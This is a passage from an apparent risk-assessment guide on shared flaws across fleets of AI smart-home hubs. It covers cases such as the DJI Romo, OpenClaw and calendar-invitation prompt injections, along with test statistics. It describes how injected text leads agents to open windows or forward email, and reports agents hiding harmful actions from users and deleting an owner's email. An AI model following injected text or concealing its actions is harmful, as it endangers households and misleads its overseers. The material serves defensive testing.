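Rezaei and colleagues also compared the kinds of weakness in companies' products, such as memory errors or missing login checks. For each maker and product type, they calculated what share of the flaws was of each kind, then scored how similar pairs of these profiles were, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Different types of product from one maker had a median score of 0.17. The same type of product from different makers scored 0.10, and unrelated products scored close to zero.

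The paper concludes that a company's shared code and working habits matter more than the type of product. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the statistical tests compared each group with the unrelated products but didn't compare the groups with each other, and the researchers calculated the two medians in different ways. They also warn that a company whose flaws all came from one researcher may look more consistent than it is, because that person tends to label flaws the same way. Still, it is reasonable to read a maker's past advisories for its cameras before buying its hub. A similar profile only means that the company makes similar mistakes, and one exploit would work on both products only if they contained the same flaw.

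### The DJI Romo permission check

The Romo is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone, made by the Chinese drone company DJI. In February 2026 Azdoufal, the researcher behind the Meari findings, wanted to steer his new Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding tool to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, then wrote his own app and connected it with the token from his vacuum. The servers failed to check that he was asking only about that machine, and gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

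Zhan and colleagues describe the credentials in this case as compromised, but Azdoufal says he used only his own valid credentials. Better password protection would not have helped, because every Romo owner already had credentials that would have worked.

The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a demonstration in which Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes. Working from another country, he produced an accurate floor plan of a colleague's home using only the serial number of the vacuum there. He could also access DJI's portable power stations, which brought the total to over 10,000 devices. A power station and a vacuum cleaner have little in common apart from their manufacturer and the servers they connect to, so an inventory of the components inside them would probably have missed that connection.

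How much control he had is less certain. Azdoufal says he had earlier steered a vacuum and watched its live video in a test with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked this kind of access to other people's machines, so the journalist saw maps and status messages but did not see a robot being hijacked. DJI told The Verge that unauthorised viewing of live video had been "extremely rare" and that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices. The 7,000 is a count of exposed machines, and nobody has shown that an attacker took over even a small share of them.

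DJI pointed out that the vacuums had always encrypted their messages to the server. Encryption stops someone from reading the messages on the way, but it doesn't stop the server from sending them to the wrong customer. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* also lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one to the European standard for consumer devices. The company doesn't give their dates, so they may have come after the flaw. An assessor who sees a certificate should find out whether the testers examined the servers' permission checks as well as the device.

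The back end that exposed every vacuum also let DJI repair them all. DJI says it found the problem itself in late January and corrected it with updates on 8 and 10 February. Owners did not have to do anything. By contrast, many owners of Danfoss refrigeration controllers had still not installed patches more than a year after their release. Fixing a central flaw protects all owners at the same time, including those who never install updates.

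This depends on the maker doing the repair properly. DJI's first update missed some of its servers. The company told The Verge it had resolved the issue, but about half an hour later thousands of robots were still reporting to Azdoufal's laptop. His access ended by the next morning, although he said other flaws remained. During that time, owners could do little except unplug their robots, and they could not check whether the repair had worked. An operator with thousands of hubs on someone else's back end should have the right to test a fix itself once the maker announces it.

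### YoLink and Omada

YoLink, a range of smart-home devices from the American company YoSmart, had much the same flaw. Its hub has no AI agent, but it is closer to an AI hub because it relays commands to locks, garage doors and plugs. Bishop Fox's *How a $20 Smart Device Gave Me Access to Your Home* describes how the researcher Nick Cerne set up two accounts, connected a lock to one and opened it with a command from the other. YoSmart's servers had not checked whether the sender owned the lock. Device identifiers were also predictable, so an attacker might have been able to send commands to many customers' devices.

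The repair was more complicated than DJI's because the flaws were in different layers. According to CISA's *YoSmart YoLink Smart Hub* (2026), YoSmart fixed a missing permission check and a problem with long-lasting logins on its servers, without users needing to act. It fixed a third flaw by automatically updating the hub's software. For the fourth, unencrypted messages, users had to update the phone app. YoSmart maintains that this flaw affected only the old app, not the hub, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59448* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. CISA knew of no attacks that used any of the four flaws.

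Hubs sold under the same product name also differed. In *YoLink YS1603-UC hub vulnerabilities*, a discussion on Home Assistant's forum, a customer said the company had told him that the hub update was only for newer hardware and that his 2021 model did not have the flaw. His account is second-hand, but it is a good reason to count hubs by hardware version. Older hardware would not have protected a customer from the missing check on the servers.

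Severity scores are a poor guide to how far a flaw like this reaches. CISA gave the YoLink permission flaw 4.9 out of 10 (medium) and the similar missing check at Yarbo 8.1 (high). The scores reflect how hard an attack is and how much it harms the affected system, but not the number of customers affected. An operator that fixes everything above 7 first would have left YoLink's flaw for later, even though it let one account open another customer's lock.

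TP-Link's Omada line of routers, switches and Wi-Fi access points, sold to small and medium businesses, has a flaw that the company can't repair on its servers alone. When someone plugs in a new unit, it finds a controller, either in the building or in the cloud, and receives its settings, passwords and updates from there. This is called zero-touch provisioning. A back end does much the same job as the controller when an owner registers a new AI hub.

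Forescout found 15 new vulnerabilities in this system. The central problem, according to its *Zero-Touch Provisioning Is a Fleet-Scale Attack Vector*, was that TP-Link had built cryptographic keys into its controllers. An attacker who extracted the keys could impersonate a genuine controller. TP-Link had used the same design in its VIGI security cameras, Festa routers, and Tapo and Kasa smart-home products, so a weakness in its business network products also affected lamps and plugs in private homes.

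Forescout found more than 1,800 Omada controllers open to the internet. The affected phone apps have over 70 million downloads, from which Forescout estimates three to seven million active accounts. None of these figures is a count of the devices that one attack could take over. TP-Link accepts that the flaws existed but stresses that the attacks require combining several of them, and that some attacks work only while a customer is setting up a device. That makes a sudden takeover of the whole range unlikely, but a contractor that installs equipment every week gives an attacker many more chances to attack during setup than a household that does it once.

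TP-Link fixed one flaw in the cloud service automatically (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-9292*, 2026). For the rest, it asks customers to update controllers, devices and apps, and to replace passwords and other secrets where appropriate. Forescout adds that installers should not give every device the same password. One industrial estate that uses Omada has nine controllers and nearly 150 access points, so these steps could take whoever maintains it several days. TP-Link did not issue CVE numbers for four of the 15 findings, so a study like the one from Twente would miss them.

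### A worked example with 50,000 home hubs

Suppose that a maker has 50,000 AI hubs in homes and an assessor has filled in the table. All the figures are invented.

| Layer | What the assessor found | Hubs that one flaw could affect | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and development kit | The older model and the newer one have different chips and kits | 35,000 (older) or 15,000 (newer) | Chip maker, then hub maker |
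| Firmware and libraries | Both models use the same networking library | 50,000 | Hub maker, plus 4,000 owners who install updates by hand |
| Default passwords and settings | Early hubs came with one password, which some owners never changed | 3,000 | Owners, or the hub maker through a forced change |
| Keys and device tokens | Each hub has its own key, except in one factory batch | 2,000 | Hub maker |
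| Back end | All hubs are registered except those that owners run locally | 46,000 | Hub maker |
| Update service | The registered hubs install updates automatically | 46,000 | Hub maker |
| Contractor | One firm installed hubs in 60 blocks of flats and uses one login for all of them | 6,000 | Contractor |

The assessor should not add up these numbers, because the same hub appears in several rows. A hub in one of the blocks of flats may also have the older chip and the shared library. The largest number in the table, 50,000, is the most hubs that any one of these flaws could affect. The actual number may be lower, since attackers may be unable to reach many of the hubs.

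Having two models gives some protection against a flaw in a chip's development kit, but none against a flaw in the networking library. An automatic update can fix a library flaw on 46,000 hubs. The other 4,000 stay vulnerable until their owners act, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. A permission flaw in the back end would affect almost as many hubs at the start, but the maker could fix it for all of them at once. The maker should therefore have a way to contact the owners of those 4,000 hubs about library flaws, and should regularly test the back end with two separate accounts.

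The contractor's login may be the best place to start, even though it affects only 12% of the fleet. Each block has about 100 hubs, so an intruder with that login could unlock every flat in a building on the same night, and the residents would all need the same locksmith at once. The contractor can remove most of this risk by using a separate login for each building, without waiting for new software.

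Suppose the assessor asks who makes the circuit board and learns that the factory sells the same hub, with the same firmware, to a second brand that has 30,000 in use. The maker's fleet is still 50,000, but a firmware exploit would work on up to 80,000 hubs. If the exploit cost $200,000 to develop, the attacker would break even at $2.50 per hub instead of $4. An insurer that covers both brands should count them together for this flaw. The maker should also arrange for the factory to pass on every vulnerability report from the other brand, because any flaw reported there is probably in its own hubs too.

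## Testing the AI agent that every hub runs

The worked example left out one shared layer, the agent. An assessor can find the model inside a hub on a list of parts, but has to test the agent to find out how it behaves.

An ordinary controller, like those in the French supermarkets, carries out a fixed set of commands for whoever is logged in. An agent chooses which commands to run, based partly on text from outsiders, such as emails, calendar invitations and web pages. An attacker can therefore influence a hub without connecting to it, for example by sending a message that the owner asks the agent to read. Restricting access to the login page does not prevent this.

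The agent also holds many permissions. A thermostat can change the temperature and little else, whereas a household agent may be able to read the calendar, send messages, switch on the boiler and open the windows. Someone who adds an instruction to the calendar may be able to make the agent open the windows.

Hubs of the same kind also share a model, the maker's standing instructions to it and any popular add-ons. If other makers rent the same model, their hubs have its weaknesses too. The inventory should have a row for each model, set of instructions and add-on, with the version and the number of hubs that use it.

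### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw shows what can happen when many people install the same agent in a hurry. It is an open-source personal assistant, launched in November 2025 and formerly named Clawdbot and Moltbot. Its owner installs it on a computer or rented server and sends it instructions through a messaging app. If the owner allows it, it can read files, use the browser, send messages and run commands. The copies in the scans described below were mostly on computers and servers, not household hubs, but OpenClaw can also run a home, and Zhan and colleagues used it for the agents in their home installation.

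In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the vulnerability now listed as CVE-2026-25253. Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in their browser. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted an address without checking it and could send the owner's login token to an attacker's server. The owner only had to click a malicious link. The attacker could then change the agent's safety settings and run commands on the computer.

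The flaw also affected copies whose control page strangers could not open from the internet. These copies accepted connections only from the computer they ran on, but the owner's browser made the connection for the attacker.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw and two other serious ones in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the release date as 30 January. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appeared on 1 February. So owners had two or three days to install the patch before the flaw became public.

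### What the February scans counted

SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw control pages that a stranger could reach. News reports on its findings, from 9 February onwards, give totals that seem to contradict each other. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* explains the two lower totals. The scan found 40,214 instances, or running copies, at 28,663 internet addresses, an average of 1.4 per address.

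The highest total, over 135,000, also counts copies but was taken later. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, describes it as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to new users, but new installations alone are unlikely to have more than tripled the number so quickly. The company's first search, for the title of the control page, found 24,034 copies, and a search for the page's icon then raised the count to 40,214. Some of the later increase may likewise have come from finding copies that were already online.

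The name on the control page gives the best estimate of how many copies ran old versions. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* found 23,505 active control pages, of which 9,280 still used the name Clawdbot and 9,048 used Moltbot. The project adopted the name OpenClaw on 29 January, the same day as the patch, so those 18,328 pages (78%) probably belonged to unpatched copies. The estimate covers only active pages, and the name is an indirect sign of the version.

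Other figures for the vulnerable share are harder to interpret. According to the first reports, 63% of deployments were vulnerable, and attackers could run their own code on 12,812 of them. But 12,812 is 32% of the copies, or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must include other flaws or refer to a smaller group. After an update, SecurityScorecard put the share open to such an attack at 35.4%, which matches 15,200 of 42,900 addresses. An assessor who needs one number for old versions should use the 78% and state what it covers.

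None of these figures measures how many copies were broken into. An exposed copy has a control page that strangers can reach, although a password may keep them out. A vulnerable copy has a flaw that someone could exploit, and a compromised copy is one that someone has taken over. The first reports linked 549 copies to earlier breaches, which SiliconANGLE (2026) took as a sign that some were already compromised. SecurityScorecard explains that the link means the organisation hosting the copy appears in records of past breaches, which could have happened years before OpenClaw existed.

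The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation as of 4 February. *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, an entry in an OECD incident monitor, claims that attackers were exploiting the flaws. But its text is marked as AI-generated and gives no count of victims, so it is weak evidence of how many copies attackers took over.

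The 135,000 figure is therefore far too high an estimate of compromised copies. It isn't an upper limit on vulnerable copies either, because CVE-2026-25253 also affected copies that an internet scan couldn't detect. A maker of AI hubs could avoid relying on such scans by having each hub report its version to the back end.

### Malicious add-ons and the position in late 2026

The evidence of actual harm is better for OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills. Owners download them from a marketplace named ClawHub, and skills can contain code with access to the computer's files and the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 14 fake skills that infected computers while posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. Security companies later found hundreds of malicious skills, at least one of which stole cryptocurrency, according to Briefly's *DIY AI bot farm OpenClaw is a security 'dumpster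 fire'*, a summary of an article in The Register.

Unlike a flaw in the main program, an add-on exposes only the owners who install it to attack, but they bring it inside the firewall themselves. OpenClaw's security model then treats installed plugins as trusted, according to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), an advisory about a different flaw that could leak login details. A hub maker that opens a marketplace should count the installations of every add-on and be able to remove any of them from the whole fleet.

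By late 2026 OpenClaw had become more secure in some respects. The security company Trail of Bits audited it and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two high in severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, reports that the developers had fixed all those that needed action by September. Several of the vulnerabilities involved permissions that did not carry over correctly from one step of an agent's task to the next. In a household, for example, a guest's running task might still be able to use the lock just after the owner had cancelled the guest's access.

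Some defaults were still weak in version 2.0, released in August. Its isolated area for running untrusted code was off by default, and it stored passwords unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described OpenClaw as a major security challenge.

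### Whether a prompt injection repeats like a code exploit

The exploit for CVE-2026-25253 was ordinary code, so once it worked on one unpatched copy, it would probably work on most others whose owners clicked the link. A prompt injection is less predictable because the model's context and output both vary from hub to hub.

Small changes in context can affect whether an attack succeeds. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent that worked in five steps, using 20 scenarios such as forwarding private email. The attack succeeded in 60% of trials when the agent read the injected text at the first step and in none at the fifth. With 20 trials, an observed 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Another company's model never followed the injected instructions. Success at the first step ranged from 25% to 75% across wordings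 of the attack, but the differences were not statistically significant.

An attack's success rate also depends on its purpose. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of software that processes industrial documents, 1,953 of 3,000 injections succeeded (65.1%). Attempts to falsify information worked in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to suppress it worked in 27% to 78%. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) recorded a much lower rate, with full success in under 6% of 14,560 runs on one agent. These tests used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so averaging their results would not give a useful rate for an AI hub.

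A low attack success rate still matters in a large fleet. If one message reached 50,000 hubs and worked 2% of the time, it would succeed on about 1,000 of them. An attacker can also try the same hub repeatedly. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a hub that resists a message once may resist it every time, but an attacker can change the wording.

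One trial on live agents was much less successful. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) posted requests on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether agents would run a command, and had "minimal success". Nobody could tell how many of the accounts were agents rather than people or spam programs, so the experiment doesn't give a success rate. It does suggest that sending the same request to thousands of agents won't necessarily take over most of them.

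### Tests on home assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the best-known demonstration of an attack on a commercial home assistant. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts, with real devices in a real apartment. The attacker's text arrived in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. When the resident asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and treated the attacker's text as instructions. Later in the conversation, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

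Google had already separated the agent that reads the calendar from the one that controls the home, and neither could start the other. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the attacker's text, to a central model that could start both. A maker that has split its agent into several parts should therefore test the whole system, since each part may behave correctly on its own.

The study rated roughly seven in ten of its 14 attack scenarios as high risk or worse. The researchers scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, including equipment, expertise, preparation time and what the victim has to do, and averaged the scores. Most attacks averaged about 2.5, which they called "very likely", meaning easy to attempt. The ratings don't measure how often an attack works, and the main text describes demonstrations without giving success rates, so an insurer can't use the ratings to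 estimate how many homes an attack would compromise.

The attacker could target more homes with little extra work by sending the same invitation to more people. However, the attacker would need each person's email address, and some calendar settings keep out invitations from unknown senders.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", but before the paper appeared it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software to detect injected instructions. The researchers estimated, again by judgement rather than by repeating the attacks, that their proposed defences would reduce the average score to about 1.2, or "unlikely", and the risk of opened windows from critical to medium.

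A smaller study, *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), did count unsafe actions. It recorded 17 short scenes in a home, with speech from a television, text on a screen, conversations between people and a few genuine commands. The agent should have acted in three scenes and done nothing in the other 14. Single models took between zero and four unsafe actions in those 14, depending on the model and the information it received.

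Those results look less safe given that no single model acted in any of the three scenes where it should have, one of which showed a person falling. A program that always refused would have scored 82% for accuracy, as high as the best system in the study. One model also changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers ran the test five times. The study can't be used to estimate a rate for a fleet because it had so few scenes, and a screen or television appeared to give commands in only three of them. But it is a strong reason to run each test more than once and to include commands that the agent should obey.

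### Attacks that transfer between models

The largest public test is a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with government institutes and AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included home automation as well as email, shopping and programming. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

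The 0.5% rate counts every attempt, including failed drafts. An attacker would send out only the version that worked best, so the rate does not mean that a finished attack would work on one hub in 200. Participants also kept finding new successes at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition.

Unlike most attackers, however, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Many tools were simulated, so the results for home automation don't come from real locks or heaters.

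The researchers also tried successful attacks on other models. Some general strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Other attacks did not transfer, including 95 that worked on one open model but failed on every closed model. Transfer may look more common than it is, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next.

Two fleets with different models are therefore only partly separate. An attacker who finds a strategy that beats one model may be able to reuse it on the other with little extra work. Two hub brands that use the same model are even less separate, even if their chips, servers and installers differ. Their instructions and tools may also differ, so the assessor should run the attacks that succeeded on one brand against the other and count how many still work.

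### Three architectures on one testbed

The test should cover more than the success rate, because the system around the model determines what else can go wrong. Zhan and colleagues compared cloud, local and mixed systems, and measured the local one most closely. In a ten-minute session, messages for 280 device operations stayed within the home's private network, while ten calls to a cloud model sent about 65,000 bytes to three outside addresses. The workloads differed, so the comparison shows only the direction of the effect.

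Messages could be forged even though they stayed inside the network. The local message service accepted commands with a false sender, commands with no sender and old commands sent again. Anyone with a login to that service could have impersonated one of the agents. After several forged messages, the main agent also began to refuse genuine commands from its owner, who had to use a separate messaging app to regain control. An attacker could therefore use forged messages to lock owners out without taking over the agent.

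The researchers also disconnected one agent from Wi-Fi. It could not receive commands or send records of its actions for 35.7 seconds. Its backup connection was a cable link meant for software developers, so an ordinary hub might recover faster.

This testbed began with three computers and later grew to five. Failures found on it show what can go wrong, and an assessor can try to reproduce each failure on another hub. But the testbed is far too small to show how often the failures occur or whether thousands of hubs would have them at once. To estimate that, the assessor needs repeated trials on the hub and a count of how many others share its configuration.

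### A test plan for the assessor

Testing should take place on spare hubs with test accounts and harmless devices, such as a lamp in place of a boiler. Before starting, the assessor should define success as an action the equipment takes, such as the hub sending an unlock command. The agent's account isn't reliable evidence, since many successful attacks in the competition left no sign in the reply. The scoring method also affects the results. In the DeepSeek test, two methods applied to the same 14,560 runs gave nearly the same result for full success, but the rate of partial compliance was 2.0% under one and 7.3% under the other.

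The same tasks should then run without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes this step because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants without any injected text. In one of its email tests, this happened 2% of the time, compared with 34% to 79% with an attack. Agents can also do other damage without an attack. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that began deleting its owner's email in bulk, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The test should also include genuine commands, so that a hub that refuses everything doesn't pass.

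The configurations should reflect how people use the fleet and vary the model, the exposed devices, the add-ons, the language and the place where the attacker's text appears. If a hub can switch to another model when its usual one fails, the assessor should force the switch and test both models. The assessor should record trials in which the agent never reached the attacker's text in a separate column, because they don't show whether the agent would have resisted.

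Each configuration needs many trials. Suppose an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives about the same limit. At that rate, an attack tried once on each of 50,000 hubs would succeed on about 1,500 of them.

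| Trials with no success | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Hubs out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The last column is a limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that every hub reads the text once, under the same conditions as in the test. It applies only to the attacks that the assessor tried, and a better attack could succeed far more often. The assessor should therefore use a fixed set of attacks, to allow comparison over time, and also pay skilled testers to invent new ones for this hub.

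When some attacks succeed, the report should give an interval as well as a percentage. Five successes in 100 trials, for example, give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. The assessor should also calculate a rate for each configuration before combining them. Suppose 46,000 of the 50,000 hubs use a cloud model and 4,000 use a small local one (invented figures). The attack succeeds in 2 of 1,000 trials on the cloud model and 120 of 300 on the local model. If every hub received the text, about 92 cloud hubs and 1,600 local hubs would follow it. Testing only the cloud model would have missed almost all of the affected hubs. The interval for the number of affected local hubs is about 1,400 to 1,800, which is precise enough to justify fixing the local hubs first.

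The whole test needs repeating after each change to the model, the instructions, the tools or a widely used add-on. OpenClaw had to fix a related flaw about two weeks after CVE-2026-25253, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). A cloud model can also change for every hub on the same day, so the hub maker's contract should require the model's supplier to give notice of changes.

A retest with only 100 trials may miss a serious change. If an attack succeeded 0 times in 100 before an update and 3 times in 100 after it, the difference could easily be chance. If the update had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the second test about one time in eight. A rise from 0 to 30 in 1,000 would be the same increase in the success rate, but it would leave little doubt that the update had made the hubs easier to attack.

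## Estimating how many hubs one flaw could take, and how fast

The success rate from these tests is one of four numbers in an estimate of how many hubs an exploit could take over:

hubs taken over = fleet size × share on a vulnerable version × share of those that the attacker can reach × success rate on the hubs reached

Suppose a maker has 50,000 hubs and 60% of them (30,000) run a version with the flaw. The attacker can reach 20% of those (6,000), and the exploit works on 80% of those 6,000. The estimate is 50,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4,800 hubs, just under a tenth of the fleet. The estimate should include a date, because the vulnerable share changes as hubs install the patch.

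### Measuring each share among the hubs that are left

The 20% has to be the reachable share of the vulnerable hubs, not of the whole fleet. The two often differ, because an owner who ignores updates is also more likely to have left a login page open to the internet. Suppose the maker counts its hubs and gets this result (invented figures):

| | Reachable | Not reachable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
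| Vulnerable version | 9,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| Patched version | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

Across the fleet, 20% of hubs are reachable, but the share is 30% among vulnerable hubs and only 5% among patched ones. The correct estimate is therefore 50,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7,200 hubs, 50% more than the 4,800 we would get from the fleet-wide share.

An assessor who knows only the two fleet-wide shares can do little more than guess how many hubs the exploit could take. It could take 8,000 if all 10,000 reachable hubs ran the vulnerable version, or none if they all had the patch. The maker can settle the question by counting the hubs that are both vulnerable and reachable.

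The 80% figure must likewise come from tests on hubs like the reachable ones, which may be older than a tester's spare unit and have different settings.

Each route to the hub needs its own estimate. A scan for open login pages finds the hubs that strangers can contact directly, but it would have missed the OpenClaw copies that an attacker could reach through their owners' browsers. If the flaw is a missing permission check on the maker's servers, almost every registered hub is reachable, and the version it runs doesn't matter. A prompt injection can reach the hubs whose agents will read the attacker's text. These estimates overlap, as the counts for the shared layers did, so the assessor shouldn't add them up.

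The inputs are rarely exact, so the assessor should also calculate a range. Suppose the vulnerable share is between 50% and 70%, the reachable share between 10% and 30%, and the success rate between 60% and 90%. The low values together give 1,500 hubs and the high values 9,450. Most of that spread comes from the reachable share, whose highest value is three times its lowest. If the maker found that it was 20%, the range would shrink to 3,000–6,300 hubs. In this case, counting the reachable hubs would be a better use of time than running more trials of the exploit.

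### Same average, different worst year

The reach estimate gives the loss if somebody uses the exploit. An insurer also needs to know how losses will vary from year to year, and that depends on whether the hubs fail separately or together.

Take 10,000 hubs, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a year. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 hubs a year, however the failures are connected. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from that average, is very different in the two extreme cases:

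- If the hubs fail independently, it is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Nearly every year will bring between 70 and 130 losses.
- If they all fail together or not at all, it is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the insurer loses all 10,000.

Real fleets are somewhere in between. If every pair of hubs has the same correlation ρ, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for fully shared ones, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

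variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of hubs and p is the yearly chance of compromise. For the same 10,000 hubs, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Chance that a second hub fails, given that one has | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 315 |
| 1 | 100% | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger across 10,000 hubs, because they form about 50 million pairs. An assessor comparing two individual hubs would probably never detect a correlation that small.

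Selling more policies doesn't make losses more predictable if the hubs fail together. With 20,000 hubs, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average loss, whereas it would fall from 10% of the average to 7% if the hubs failed independently.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) points out that some kinds of cyber risk are less correlated than others, so an insurer should not treat them all alike. The paper is responding to the complaint that viruses and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) make cyber risk too correlated to insure. Risks to hubs vary in the same way. A stolen phone may expose one home, a contractor's stolen login may expose 60 blocks of flats, and a flaw in a common library could affect several brands. An insurer could reasonably cover the stolen phone at an ordinary price and cap its total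 payments for the library flaw.

### When the concentration matters

A single household's chance of compromise is 1% in either case. A maker with plenty of cash that replaces broken hubs for free may also care mainly about the average. Concentration matters more when someone must keep reserves for the worst year, or when each extra failure makes the others more expensive.

Insurers' reserves are the clearest case. Suppose each compromised hub leads to a €500 claim, so that the 10,000 hubs cost €50,000 a year on average. To cover claims in all but the worst year in 200, an insurer needs €65,000 if failures are independent, enough for about 130 claims. If failures are fully shared, there is a one in 100 chance each year that every hub is compromised, so the insurer needs €5 million. The average annual cost of claims is the same, but someone has to provide the extra capital and will expect a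 return on it.

Scarce repair crews can also increase the average harm. Suppose a firm can restore 50 hubs a week. If 100 hubs fail at scattered times during the year, each is out of use for about a week, for a total of 100 hub-weeks. If 10,000 fail in one night, the last owner waits 200 weeks and the average owner 100, for a total of a million hub-weeks. That happens once in 100 years, so the yearly average is 10,000 hub-weeks, 100 times as many as with independent failures. This exaggerates the difference, because the firm would hire help and some owners would buy another hub. But with a fixed number of crews, ten times as many simultaneous failures cause about 100 times as much lost service.

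Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures, because sites that would normally help one another can't if they fail together. A shop whose freezer fails can move its stock to a neighbouring branch, unless that branch's freezers have failed on the same night. An assessor should ask what each site would do if its hub failed, and whether that plan depends on another site with the same hub.

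### One attacker or a chain of infections

Actuaries separate cyber losses by cause. A mistake inside one company affects only that company, and an insurer can average such losses over many customers. A flaw in widely used software exposes many customers to the same attacker. If the infection passes from victim to victim, each loss also makes further losses more likely, and the estimate needs a model of who is in contact with whom. An attacker could use a single hub flaw to attack many hubs directly or to spread an infection from hub to hub, at very different speeds.

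When one attacker contacts every target, the time needed is roughly the number of targets multiplied by the time per target, divided by the number of simultaneous connections. At 30 seconds per hub, working through 6,000 reachable hubs one at a time would take 50 hours, and 100 simultaneous connections would cut that to half an hour. An attack through a back end can be faster still. Azdoufal's laptop catalogued cloud-managed DJI devices at about 12 a second, a rate that would cover 50,000 hubs in just over an hour, although he was reading the devices' messages and not taking control of them.

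In a chain of infections, the hijacked devices look for new victims themselves. The attack starts slowly, speeds up as more devices join the search and slows again when few targets are left. The logistic equation describes this pattern:

dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/K)

I is the number of infected devices at time t, K is the number that the exploit could take in total, and r is the growth rate at the start. The equation gives the number of new infections per hour. They rise with I because every infected device is searching, and the bracket shrinks towards zero as I approaches K. If I₀ devices are infected at the start, the solution is:

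I(t) = K / [1 + (K/I₀ − 1) × e^(−rt)]

The early doubling time is 0.693/r. Suppose an attacker starts with 10 hubs, the exploit could infect 4,800, and the number of infected hubs doubles every 75 minutes at first.

| Hours since the start | Infected hubs | Share of the 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 155 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,672 | 35% |
| 15 | 4,297 | 90% |
| 20 | 4,765 | 99% |

If the maker stopped the spread after five hours, it would save 97% of the vulnerable hubs, but after 15 hours few would be left to save. Even a response within the first hour would be too late against one attacker with 100 connections.

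Uniformity also makes the infection spread faster. Suppose each infected device tries s addresses an hour, chosen at random from N possible addresses. Each try has a (K − I)/N chance of finding a vulnerable, uninfected hub, so the I infected devices together produce s × I × (K − I)/N new infections an hour. This is the logistic equation with r = s × K/N. Doubling the number of vulnerable hubs therefore doubles both the growth rate and the eventual loss. In the example, if 9,600 hubs were vulnerable instead of 4,800, half of them would be infected in about six hours instead of 11.

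This model assumes that every hub is equally easy to find and that nobody patches or disconnects anything during the attack. It also assumes that attackers search at random, which they don't have to do if they already have a list of targets.

### Mirai in 2016

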